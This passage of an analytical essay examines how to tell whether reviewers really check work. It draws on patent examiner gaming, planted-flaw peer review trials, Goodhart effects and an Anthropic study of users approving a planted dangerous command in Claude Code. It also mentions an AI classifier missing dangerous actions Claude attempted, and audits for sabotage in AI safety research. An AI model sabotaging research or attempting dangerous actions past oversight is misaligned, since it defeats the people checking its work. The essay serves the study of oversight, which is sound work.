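The rushed decisions were mostly rejections. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that before 2011, examiners were far less likely to allow an application on the last day of the two-week quota period than on other days. The gap was 60% to 100% of the average allowance rate for first decisions. Yet the office eventually granted both groups of applications at nearly the same rate. Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to examiners who ran out of time and wrote flimsy rejections, for example by citing an article that plainly didn't describe the invention.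 These examiners could then examine the application properly in the next round, whereas a hasty grant would have been final. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that some examiners may instead have saved the difficult cases for last.

Time pressure raised approval rates when examiners had fewer hours for the whole case, because they don't have to give reasons for a grant. It lowered approval rates when they had a deadline that afternoon, because a rejection earned the same credit and they could correct it later. Checking only for unusually high approval rates would therefore have missed the rushed decisions at the deadline.

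In 2011 the patent office began to score examiners on the average number of days they took, with quarterly bonuses of 0.25% to 0.75% of salary. The share of first decisions made on the last day of the period fell by about half, and their outcomes no longer differed from those on other days. Total examination times also fell. Frakes and Wasserman found no loss of accuracy when they compared decisions with those of the European Patent Office.

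An internal investigation found that examiners could do well on the new score while old cases piled up. *Abuse of Telework Program at USPTO*, a report by Steckler, the office's chief administrative officer, explains that a case past its maximum time no longer had a due date, and that an examiner could offset it by finishing newer cases quickly. In the 2012 fiscal year, 3,639 examiners rated satisfactory or better let a total of 26,216 applications run past the limit. The office also paid more than 800 timeliness awards to people with such cases.

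Bunching at the end of each quarter also continued. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that, between late 2009 and early 2014, up to 20% of examiners submitted more than half of a quarter's work in its last four weeks. Of the supervisors interviewed in the internal investigation, 71% thought this could harm quality. One said that under the pressure to approve, "you cannot spend enough time reviewing." Quality reviewers found more than 150 errors in decisions by these examiners, but without an error rate for other examiners, we can't tell whether the bunched work was worse.

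### Credit for unfinished work

Some examiners submitted work that they knew was incomplete, a practice known as patent mortgaging. According to *Abuse of USPTO's Telework Program* (Zinser, 2014), testimony to Congress by the department's inspector general, a senior examiner would submit an unfinished decision just before a deadline and receive credit at once. Administrative staff would notice that something was missing and return the decision for the examiner to finish. The applicant never saw the incomplete version, but the production record showed that the examiner had met the quota.

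Steckler describes an examiner who mortgaged nine decisions at the end of the 2011 fiscal year, which saved her from a performance warning and made her eligible for several awards.

Mortgaging is hard to detect from the log. In 2013, staff returned at least one decision to 91% of examiners, and most of those returns may have been for honest mistakes. Between October 2008 and August 2014, the patent office received allegations of mortgaging against 121 examiners, 64 of them in the last eleven months. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General could not tell whether mortgaging had increased or the patent office had started looking harder for it.

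### Claimed hours and charged errors

Time records were no more reliable than output records. In Steckler's report, 35 of 49 supervisors believed that some examiners waited to see how much they had produced and then claimed a matching number of hours. Time sheets filled in this way would show a steady number of hours per application no matter how long the work took. One supervisor had photographed an examiner's screen running a "mouse mover", a program that makes an idle computer look busy. The office never formally issued the 32-page report, and a 16-page version it gave the inspector general reached no conclusion on whether examiners reported their time accurately.

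The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *OIG Analysis of Patent Examiners' Time and Attendance* (2016) checked time sheets against building entry, network and computer records. It found 137,622 claimed hours without supporting evidence over nine months, among about 8,100 examiners. That is only about 17 hours each, but the test was lenient. If an examiner entered the building at 9 a.m. and left no exit record, the analysis counted her as working until 10 p.m., up to the number of hours she had claimed. It also counted time connected to the network as work. The records could therefore show only the most an examiner might have worked.

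A small group of 296 examiners accounted for 39% of the unsupported hours, and 226 of them had above-average performance ratings. The inspector general's office took the overall results as a sign that production targets were out of date and too easy. This and the finding that examiners have too little time can both be true, because an examiner can meet a quota in fewer hours than the patent office allots by searching less, and the quota doesn't measure how well she searched.

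The office also scored examiners on quality, but its formula hid most errors. Supervisors had to review only four of an examiner's decisions a year. They divided the number with errors by the total number of decisions the examiner had completed, so every unreviewed decision counted as correct. An examiner who completed 73 decisions and had errors in all four that were reviewed had an error rate of 5.5%, which earned the rating "commendable". Completing more decisions lowered the rate further. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, over 95% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings in the fiscal years 2011 to 2013. Over the same period, 264 examiners received written warnings about production and seven about quality.

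Supervisors also had a reason not to charge examiners with errors, because examiners could contest each charge in a long process. A correct formula would have helped only a little. Independent reviewers found errors in about 4% of final decisions, and at that rate a random sample of four decisions contains no errors 85% of the time.

### Allotted hours and minutes in a log

Frakes and Wasserman's study is good evidence that reviewers approve more weak claims when an organisation cuts their time, at least where approval is the default, though some of the effect may come from lighter supervision. We can infer much less from it about the researcher who approved forty reports after about four minutes each. He chose his own times and could spend the fewest minutes on the reports he had least reason to doubt, whereas the pay scale cut an examiner's hours on every application, easy or hard.

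To find out how a four-minute limit affects a reviewer's verdicts, the manager would have to impose it on randomly chosen reports, allow more time for the rest, and have someone check both groups thoroughly.

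## Experiments with planted flaws

A thorough check of both groups would be slow, and it might not show whether a claim about deception is correct. The manager could instead use planted flaws, which are errors inserted into items on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches them. Because she knows which reports she altered, she has ground truth for them and can measure responsiveness to quality directly.

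In a full version of the test, the tester takes reports that several people have already checked closely and makes a copy of each with one serious error. Reviewers are randomly assigned either the original or the flawed copy of each report. Suppose a reviewer sees twenty flawed copies and the originals of twenty other reports, and rejects 14 of the copies and 2 of the originals. The hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so responsiveness, the difference between them, is 60 points. The originals are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw.

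*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied how far people rely on AI-written drafts. Three of its five drafts contained errors and two did not, so the researchers could count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Most experiments on research papers have used only flawed papers, so they measure how many errors reviewers find but not how often the same reviewers would object to sound work.

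### Errors inserted into medical papers

In a 1998 trial published in JAMA, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know it was part of a study. Those reviewers did about as well as the rest, so the experimental setting probably didn't cause the low score.

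In a later, larger trial at the BMJ, first reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the team added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. According to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, also reports that reviewers in such trials find between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors.

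Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, compared the errors that reviewers found with the verdicts they gave. They invented a clinical trial of a migraine treatment, put ten major and thirteen minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Of the 203 who replied, 199 made a recommendation:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Share of major errors found |
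|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended acceptance found fewer than half as many major errors as those who recommended rejection. Similarly, in the BMJ trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed bias in how it assigned patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Approving a badly flawed paper is therefore a fairly good sign that the reviewer missed much of what was wrong. But even the reviewers who rejected Baxt's paper missed six in ten of the major errors, and 68% of all the reviewers did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions.

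These counts understate what some reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist who had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's altered papers recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look further if the editors wanted more. An experimenter would have recorded three errors found and the rest missed, although those three were enough to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found fatal flaws.

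A paper with nine major errors is also much easier to reject than a paper with one. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the reviewer has a 96% chance of spotting at least one of nine. A research report that looks convincing to its author probably has one or two serious problems, so the share of errors found is more relevant to the manager than the share of papers rejected.

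### Checking the log against known errors

Planted errors can also test the signals in a review log. Callaham reported in 1998 on 395 reviewers at one journal, 124 of whom had reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors' ratings of a reviewer's past work correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws the reviewer reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws they found.

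This doesn't necessarily conflict with Baxt's result. Baxt gave every reviewer the same paper, so any difference in verdicts had to come from the reviewers, while an acceptance rate also depends on which papers an editor sent each reviewer.

Review time was no better a guide to review quality in the BMJ trial. After the first paper, some of the reviewers received training, either in a one-day workshop or from a self-study package. On the second paper, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors on average, while the untrained group found 2.13. The groups' average review times didn't differ significantly, so a manager who saw only the times would have missed a difference of about 40% or more in errors found. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups' advantage was no longer statistically clear. All the groups reported spending less time on that paper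 than on the earlier two, yet they found no fewer errors. This doesn't prove that faster reviews are as good, because the reviewers recorded their own times and the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

Whether a result is positive or negative can affect how closely reviewers check it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no effect, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it. Reviewers may likewise check a report that a training method reduces deception less closely than a report that the method did nothing.

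### A fake cancer drug at 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon tested journals instead of individual reviewers. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), he describes submitting versions of one invented paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells.

The paper's main graph contradicted its conclusion. According to the caption, higher doses had a larger effect, but the data showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells were also given a solution high in alcohol, which kills cells, while the control cells were not. In a second experiment, only the treated cells received radiation, so the comparison could not show what the drug did. Two groups of biologists at Harvard read drafts to make sure that a competent reviewer would reject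 the paper. The data in the early drafts were so strange that they looked to the biologists like a possible discovery, so Bohannon replaced them with more ordinary mistakes.

By the time Science published the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Most of the rest had been abandoned by their owners or were still considering it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. A test that recorded only the final decision would not show that the reviewer had caught the flaw in those 16 cases.

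The journals' records would have been a misleading guide to how carefully they reviewed the paper. Of the journals that reached a decision, 106 showed signs of having reviewed it, but most of their reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. At most about a third of the 106 had noticed a scientific problem. Acceptances took 40 days on average and rejections took 24, so using review time as a measure of care would have favored the journals that accepted the flawed paper.

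The experiment had no control group. Bohannon agreed that this was a limitation when Retraction Watch raised it in *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). He had considered including subscription journals but found their decisions too slow. The results therefore can't show that open-access journals review papers worse than other journals do. Bohannon also didn't send out a sound version of the paper, so a journal that rejected almost everything for reasons unrelated to the science would have passed.

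The open-access journals all received essentially the same paper, so the test could still compare groups of them. Of the publishers that finished reviewing the paper, 82% of those on a well-known list of suspected "predatory" publishers accepted it, compared with 45% of those in a directory meant to list credible journals.

### Recent tests on research

Baxt's reviewers and the BMJ's worked without AI, on papers written by people. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent test closest to the manager's problem. In it, 25 people carried out 104 audits of AI safety research, with 90 minutes for each. They fully identified 17% of the planted flaws and could barely tell flawed work from sound work (an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing). They did this poorly with more than twenty times as long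 as the researcher spent on each of his forty reports, so a poor score on a hard test doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

Tests of AI reviewers can guide how to write the flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models caught nearly all of the first set, which made it useless, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. A reviewer can find a wrong number by comparing it with others in the paper, but has to know that a statement should be there to notice that it is missing.

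In Litvak's results, systems that wrote more comments generally caught more errors, which somewhat supports counting comments. But the relationship is loose, since one version of GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments and caught 66 errors, while another wrote 512 and caught 71. Litvak also did not check whether the other comments were correct, so a system might have caught more errors partly by objecting to everything.

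*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed almost all the errors, however blatant. The same grading would help distinguish human reviewers who lack expertise from those who don't read the report. The former should catch the blatant errors but miss the subtle ones, while the latter will miss both.

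### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest recent test of human approval concerns commands, which are much simpler to judge than research claims. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole pieces of work.

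Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepted that most of the commands were probably safe. We can't tell from this rate how many users do so. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A user who rejects only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything. Both rates are above the observed 97%, so users would have made nearly all of the real rejections for other reasons, such as finding a harmless command unnecessary.

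The 39% for plans is not clear evidence of closer reading either. A plan contains many choices a user may simply dislike, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different one.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that users were never asked to approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, but Claude may also have proposed better commands, or the mix of commands that still required a prompt may have changed.

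To find out whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

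Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

This decline is better evidence of habituation than the GitHub logs that Yu and colleagues studied, because a clearly dangerous command can't have improved over time, as the agents' code in those logs could have. Some of the decline may still reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

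Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so their responsiveness to quality is unknown. If they rejected harmless prompts about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users rejected prompts in general, their responsiveness was around 11 points overall and around 2 points after 50 prompts. A responsiveness of 2 points is close to approving without looking.

Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier judged dangerous, which is still under 15%. This helps to answer the objection that they may have let ambiguous commands through for good reason. The study also shows how little a second check can add. Testers blocked only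 six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using them as a backup would have raised the catches from 937 to 943.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to real work. The testers were not working on their own code, and a disaster would not have hurt them, so they had little reason to check. People protecting their own files might do much better. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default for several subscription plans of its own product the following week.

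Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

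A dangerous command fits on a line or two, and a competent programmer who reads it should recognise the danger. The testers' low score is therefore mainly a sign of inattention. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had plenty of time and knew they were looking for flaws, so their low score is more a sign of how hard flawed research is to recognise. A test for the researcher with forty reports has to distinguish failing to read carefully from failing to recognise a flaw.

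### Flaws for a report on deception

Suppose a sound report finds that a training method cut a model's deception score from 30% to 12%. The manager could ask a colleague in the researcher's field to write three flawed copies.

In the first copy, the control is wrong. The untrained model took the deception test with instructions that promised a reward for winning, while the trained model took it without them, so the fall from 30% to 12% may come from the instructions rather than the training. Bohannon's cancer-cell experiment had the same problem, and a reviewer can find it by reading the methods section.

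In the second copy, some test questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose 300 of the test's 500 questions leaked. If the model learned to answer those 300 honestly and otherwise did not change, it would still deceive on 30% of the other 200. That is 60 questions, or 12% of the whole test, so the leak could account for the entire improvement. To catch this, the reviewer must open the data files or ask how the test and training questions were kept apart.

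The third copy has a conclusion stronger than its data support. The experiment covered one small model in one bargaining game, but the conclusion in the summary is that the method reduces deception in language models generally. The methods and numbers are correct, and a reviewer only has to compare the summary with the results to find the flaw. Two-thirds of Baxt's reviewers missed this kind of error.

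A reviewer who catches the first and third flaws but never the second probably reads the reports and doesn't open the files. The manager would learn more from this pattern than from an average score, because she could then decide whether an approval is supposed to cover the files.

Each flaw has to be serious enough to change the verdict. A leak of two questions out of 500 would be an error, but a reviewer could reasonably approve the report anyway. Before using a flawed copy, the manager should have two experts read it, as Bohannon did. One expert, who knows where the flaw is, confirms that the claim no longer follows. The other looks for the flaw without help, to check that the report contains enough information to find it.

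Planting one flaw in each report is better than planting nine, because a reviewer who stops after finding a fatal problem still gets full credit. Reviewers should get credit only if they identify the flaw or ask a question that would expose it, because a rejection for an unrelated reason may be luck. People can score this reliably. In the BMJ trial, two researchers who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the errors each reviewer had found, and their counts agreed very closely.

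Sound copies are harder to obtain than flawed ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Many of these mistakes were presumably minor, and some flags may have been wrong, but published papers clearly can't be assumed to be free of errors. Suppose 10% of the reports that the manager treats as sound have serious flaws she doesn't know about. A reviewer who rejects 70% of flawed reports and 5% of sound ones would then appear to have a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, and would be penalised for noticing real errors. When a reviewer rejects a supposedly sound report, someone should check why before counting the rejection as a mistake.

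### How many planted flaws are enough

A few planted flaws can identify a very poor reviewer. If someone's true catch rate is p, the chance that they miss n flaws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with no catches is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

highest plausible catch rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten flaws this gives about 26%, so a reviewer who misses all ten may still have a catch rate of one in four, though probably not one in two. The table gives this one-sided 95% bound for larger tests, along with the usual 95% interval for a reviewer who catches 70% of the planted flaws.

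| Planted flaws | Highest plausible catch rate after no catches | Plausible catch rates after catching 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% to 93% |
| 20 | 14% | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 6% | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 60% to 79% |

Ten planted flaws are enough to reveal a serious problem, but far too few to rank reasonably good reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the manager would need about 93 planted flaws before the change and 93 after it.

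The sound reports also add uncertainty. With 50 flawed and 50 sound reports, a reviewer who catches 70% of the flaws and rejects 10% of the sound reports has a responsiveness of 60 percentage points, give or take about 15.

A reviewer who reads forty reports a day, with a planted flaw in one of every twenty, would encounter fifty flaws in five weeks. Journal referees see far too few papers for such a test. An editor could give one flawed paper to each of a hundred referees, which would yield a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any one of them. Anthropic's study, which planted one command per person, has the same limit. Its 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. The difference matters because a company would retrain particular people in the first case and change the prompts for everyone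 in the second.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted flaws are based on someone's idea of what errors look like. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of the psychology benchmark, because nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

In tests described in Anthropic's earlier post, a version of the auto-mode classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted inside the company. The artificial cases covered only leaks, so the comparison is imperfect, but a company that relied on them alone would have thought its classifier's miss rate was about a third of what it was on real actions. The small number of real cases also shows why people plant flaws. Anthropic's engineers could use only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

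The gap between planted flaws and real errors may be wider for research by AI agents. If training removes the errors that reviewers notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers wouldn't think to plant. A reviewer who misses blatant planted flaws is almost certainly failing to examine the work. Catching them shows attention and some skill, but the reviewer may still miss the errors that AI agents actually make. The manager can narrow the gap by planting real errors that her organisation discovered late, with the details changed.

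Planted flaws also can't show whether the original claim is true. A leaked test set makes an experiment worthless as evidence, but the training method it tested may still reduce deception. Planted flaws measure whether reviewers notice that the evidence doesn't support a claim, which is most of what a reviewer can be expected to do when nobody knows the truth.

### Reviewers who recognise the test

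Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted flaws. Some reviewers in the BMJ trial searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. In a company, a reviewer could compare a suspicious report with earlier versions, or notice that a number in the text no longer matches the chart. The flaws therefore need to vary, and each edit needs to be consistent throughout the report.

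Some of this learning is welcome, because a reviewer who starts checking for leaked test sets after encountering a planted one will also find real leaks. But a reviewer who checks only for the kinds of flaw that have been planted before may miss others.

Planting flaws also makes flaws more common, which can change how people review. In Lijo's example, if planted flaws raise the share of flawed drafts from 1% to 6%, and missing one is as bad as missing a real error, the ideal length of a check rises from about 50 seconds to almost ten minutes. The extra care may be worth having, but the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate before the tests began. Keeping planted flaws rare reduces this distortion but makes the test take longer.

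### Planted errors that escape

If the reviewer approves a flawed copy, somebody may use it. Bohannon wrote to each journal that accepted his paper to explain that it contained a serious mistake and withdraw it. But even a prompt warning may not remove a false claim once other people control the record. According to Retraction Watch, one editor was told that the paper was fatally flawed and needed to be retracted, and replied that a correction would be enough.

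Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only what the tester saw. The manager can similarly show the flawed copy only to the reviewer and keep the original in the shared files. An approval then takes effect only after the system has checked a sealed list of planted flaws and told the reviewer about the test. The delay has to be short but can't be skipped, because AI agents may read an approved report and start new experiments within minutes.

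## What happens when the signs of review are rewarded

Suppose the manager finds checking with planted flaws too slow and instead pays a bonus for good figures in the review log. The researcher now has a reason to produce those figures, whether or not he examines the reports. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. For example, patent examiners submitted unfinished decisions to earn credits. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) applies the law to Quorum, a journal Ozer launched in September 2026. Each submission requires a credit, which scholars earn by reviewing someone else's paper. Ozer points out that they earn it for submitting a review, even if the review isn't useful.

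The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in 1991 with a multitask model, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea: rewards for what is measurable divert effort from contributions that are harder to measure.

An invented example shows how this works in review. The researcher can spend time checking, which leaves no trace, or writing comments, which the log counts. He finds checking satisfying, but the value to him of another minute starts at 24 points and falls by one point per minute. Work also tires him, and the strain of another minute starts at zero and rises by one point per minute. Without a bonus, he writes no comments and stops checking after 12 minutes, when the strain of another minute equals its value.

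The manager then pays b points for each minute's worth of comments. If b is between 12 and 24, he works until another minute costs b points, and stops checking when another minute of it is worth only b points:

total time = b

checking time = 24 − b

commenting time = 2b − 24

With a bonus of 18 points, his total time rises from 12 minutes to 18, and he spends 12 of those minutes on comments. The log shows longer reviews and more comments, but his checking time has fallen by half, from 12 minutes to 6.

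This result holds only if the two tasks compete for the same time. If the review form asked for a number that he could find only by opening the data file, writing the comment would involve some checking, and the bonus could help. The result also requires that he did some checking for its own sake, since a reviewer who never checked has no checking to cut. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, a fixed wage may work better than any bonus.

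### A minimum review time

A reviewer can meet a minimum review time by leaving reports open. At ten minutes each, forty reports should take 400 minutes. If the reviewer keeps five open at once, the log will show 400 minutes of review after only 80.

A minimum can fail even when people can't walk away from the work. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel while withdrawing a camera and counts the growths, or polyps. In *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, doctors who averaged six minutes or more detected abnormal growths at a rate of 28.3%, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors, so withdrawal time looked like an excellent sign of care.

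*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) reports on an institution that asked all 42 of its doctors performing colonoscopies to take at least seven minutes. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but over 23,910 colonoscopies the number of polyps found per procedure did not increase from the initial 0.48. If the shorter examinations had been finding half as many polyps only because they were short, full compliance should have raised the figure to about 0.58. A likely explanation is that the slow doctors in the earlier study were also more careful, and the policy changed only how long the others took.

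Other studies found that a minimum withdrawal time did help. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* cites a randomised trial of 1,027 patients by Zhao and colleagues. Doctors found adenomas (polyps that can turn into cancer) in 36.6% of patients with a nine-minute minimum and 27.1% with a six-minute minimum. Barclay, whose practice ran the study of fast and slow doctors, says in HealthDay's *Colonoscopies Should Last at Least 6 Minutes* that detection rose dramatically after the practice tried an eight-minute minimum.

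A minimum time can therefore work if people use the extra minutes to look. Doctors who had volunteered for a trial, or who had just seen their own results, may have had more reason to do so than staff following a rule. Looking longer is also more likely to help with polyps than with research reports, because a doctor who looks in the right place can see a polyp, while a reviewer can't find a leaked test set by spending more time on the report.

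### Quotas for comments and questions

Reviewers can fill a comment quota with remarks that suit any report, such as a request to describe the setup more clearly. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found that filler also impresses people who read the comments. The researchers took one review of each of ten NeurIPS 2022 papers and made it longer without adding anything new. They turned headings into sentences, wrote out answers to multiple-choice questions, repeated the summary in other sections and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

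They then gave 458 people who had served as referees or senior committee members either an original or a padded review, along with the paper. The average rating was 3.73 out of 7 for the originals and 4.29 for the padded versions. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than a randomly chosen rating of its original 64% of the time, with ties counted as half. The gain was largest for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, so raters seem to have mistaken repetition for thoroughness. Even ratings of how well the referee had understood the paper rose by 0.25 points.

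The raters knew they were in a study, but not that it was about length, and nothing depended on their ratings. They might have read more closely if someone's bonus had been at stake. But a manager skimming forty sets of comments in a field she doesn't know would probably be easier to impress.

Quorum requires at least 150 words of comments for a first review. In the experiment, the padding alone averaged 487 words, more than three times that minimum.

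A reviewer can meet a question quota by asking questions whose answers would not change the verdict, and AI makes such questions quick and cheap to write. In the ICLR 2025 trial described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, AI feedback took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. One referee had complained that a paper on image classification had a limited focus. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise, and the referee pasted both questions into the review word for word.

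Another referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open AI models. The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer, and the referee then asked about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset. These questions may have been useful, and the referees were not gaming anything, because they had no reward to gain. But judged by the number of questions or how specific they were, the changes would have counted as better reviewing. Those measures would not have distinguished them from a third referee's revision, which supported an objection to a mathematical assumption with an argument drawn from two earlier papers.

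The organisers had randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and the system classified most of the others as not needing it. Referees who received feedback revised 27% of their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the selected group and 7 in the control group. Reviews revised after feedback grew by an average of 80 words.

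In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that the feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases. Two AI researchers produced that figure by comparing 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which. All 100 came from referees who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't show how often feedback improves reviews in general. The two raters may also have preferred longer reviews. A summary of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* warns of this bias in evaluations of AI in peer review and cites the ICLR trial as an example of such an evaluation.

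Slightly more referees in the feedback group edited at least one score before the authors replied (8.1%, compared with 7.5% in the control group), but the average change in scores was no larger. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The system was not given the scores, and its designers did not set out to change verdicts. The discussion between authors and referees became slightly longer, so the feedback may have helped authors. But a manager could not have told from the longer and more specific comments whether the referees had changed their minds about the work.

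### A score that padding doesn't raise

Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, tried to measure how well reviewers support what they write. Their method identifies each claim in a review and any evidence the reviewer gives for it. An AI model then writes out the unstated assumption, or warrant, that would connect the two, and another model rates how plausible it is. The rating runs from 0.25 to 1, and a claim without evidence gets zero. The score has two parts:

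warrant rate = sum of the ratings ÷ number of claims

WarrantScore = warrant rate × number of words

The full WarrantScore is easy to inflate because it includes the word count. When Mori and colleagues added a summary to the end of each of 1,000 reviews, the average length rose from 337 words to 572 and the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175. The warrant rate barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27.

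The warrant rate resists padding but is only weakly related to quality. It averaged 0.28 for reviews that an AI model had judged sufficient and 0.23 for those it had judged deficient. Across 509 reviews, it correlated at 0.18 with people's ratings of how objective and evidence-based the reviews were, while word count correlated at 0.33. Part of that gap may come from the raters' preference for longer reviews, which makes their ratings a poor standard for testing a measure meant to ignore length.

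A reviewer paid by warrant rate could raise it by deleting unsupported comments. Suppose a review makes ten claims and supports four of them, and the support for those four has an average rating of 0.65. The review's warrant rate is then 0.26. Deleting the six unsupported claims raises the rate to 0.65, although the reviewer has checked nothing more. One of the deleted comments may have pointed to the fatal flaw. The method also doesn't test whether the evidence is true.

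### A ceiling on approvals

The manager could limit approvals to 90% of the forty reports. The researcher can comply by rejecting any four. If four of the forty are flawed, four random rejections will catch an average of 0.4 flawed reports and block 3.6 sound ones. The rule also harms careful reviewing, since someone who receives forty sound reports has to reject four.

Rejecting the four worst-looking reports is easier to defend than rejecting four at random. But once developers train AI agents on such verdicts, a report's appearance will be an even weaker sign of which claims are wrong.

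If the log counts verdicts instead of reports, the researcher can lower his approval rate without blocking anything. He can reject five of the 40 reports in the morning, asking for a clearer legend, and approve them in the afternoon. The log then contains 40 approvals among 45 verdicts, a rate of 89%, even though all 40 reports have gone through.

### Why responsiveness is harder to fake

Rejecting reports at random changes the approval rate but leaves responsiveness to quality at zero on average. To raise responsiveness, the reviewer needs some information about which reports are flawed.

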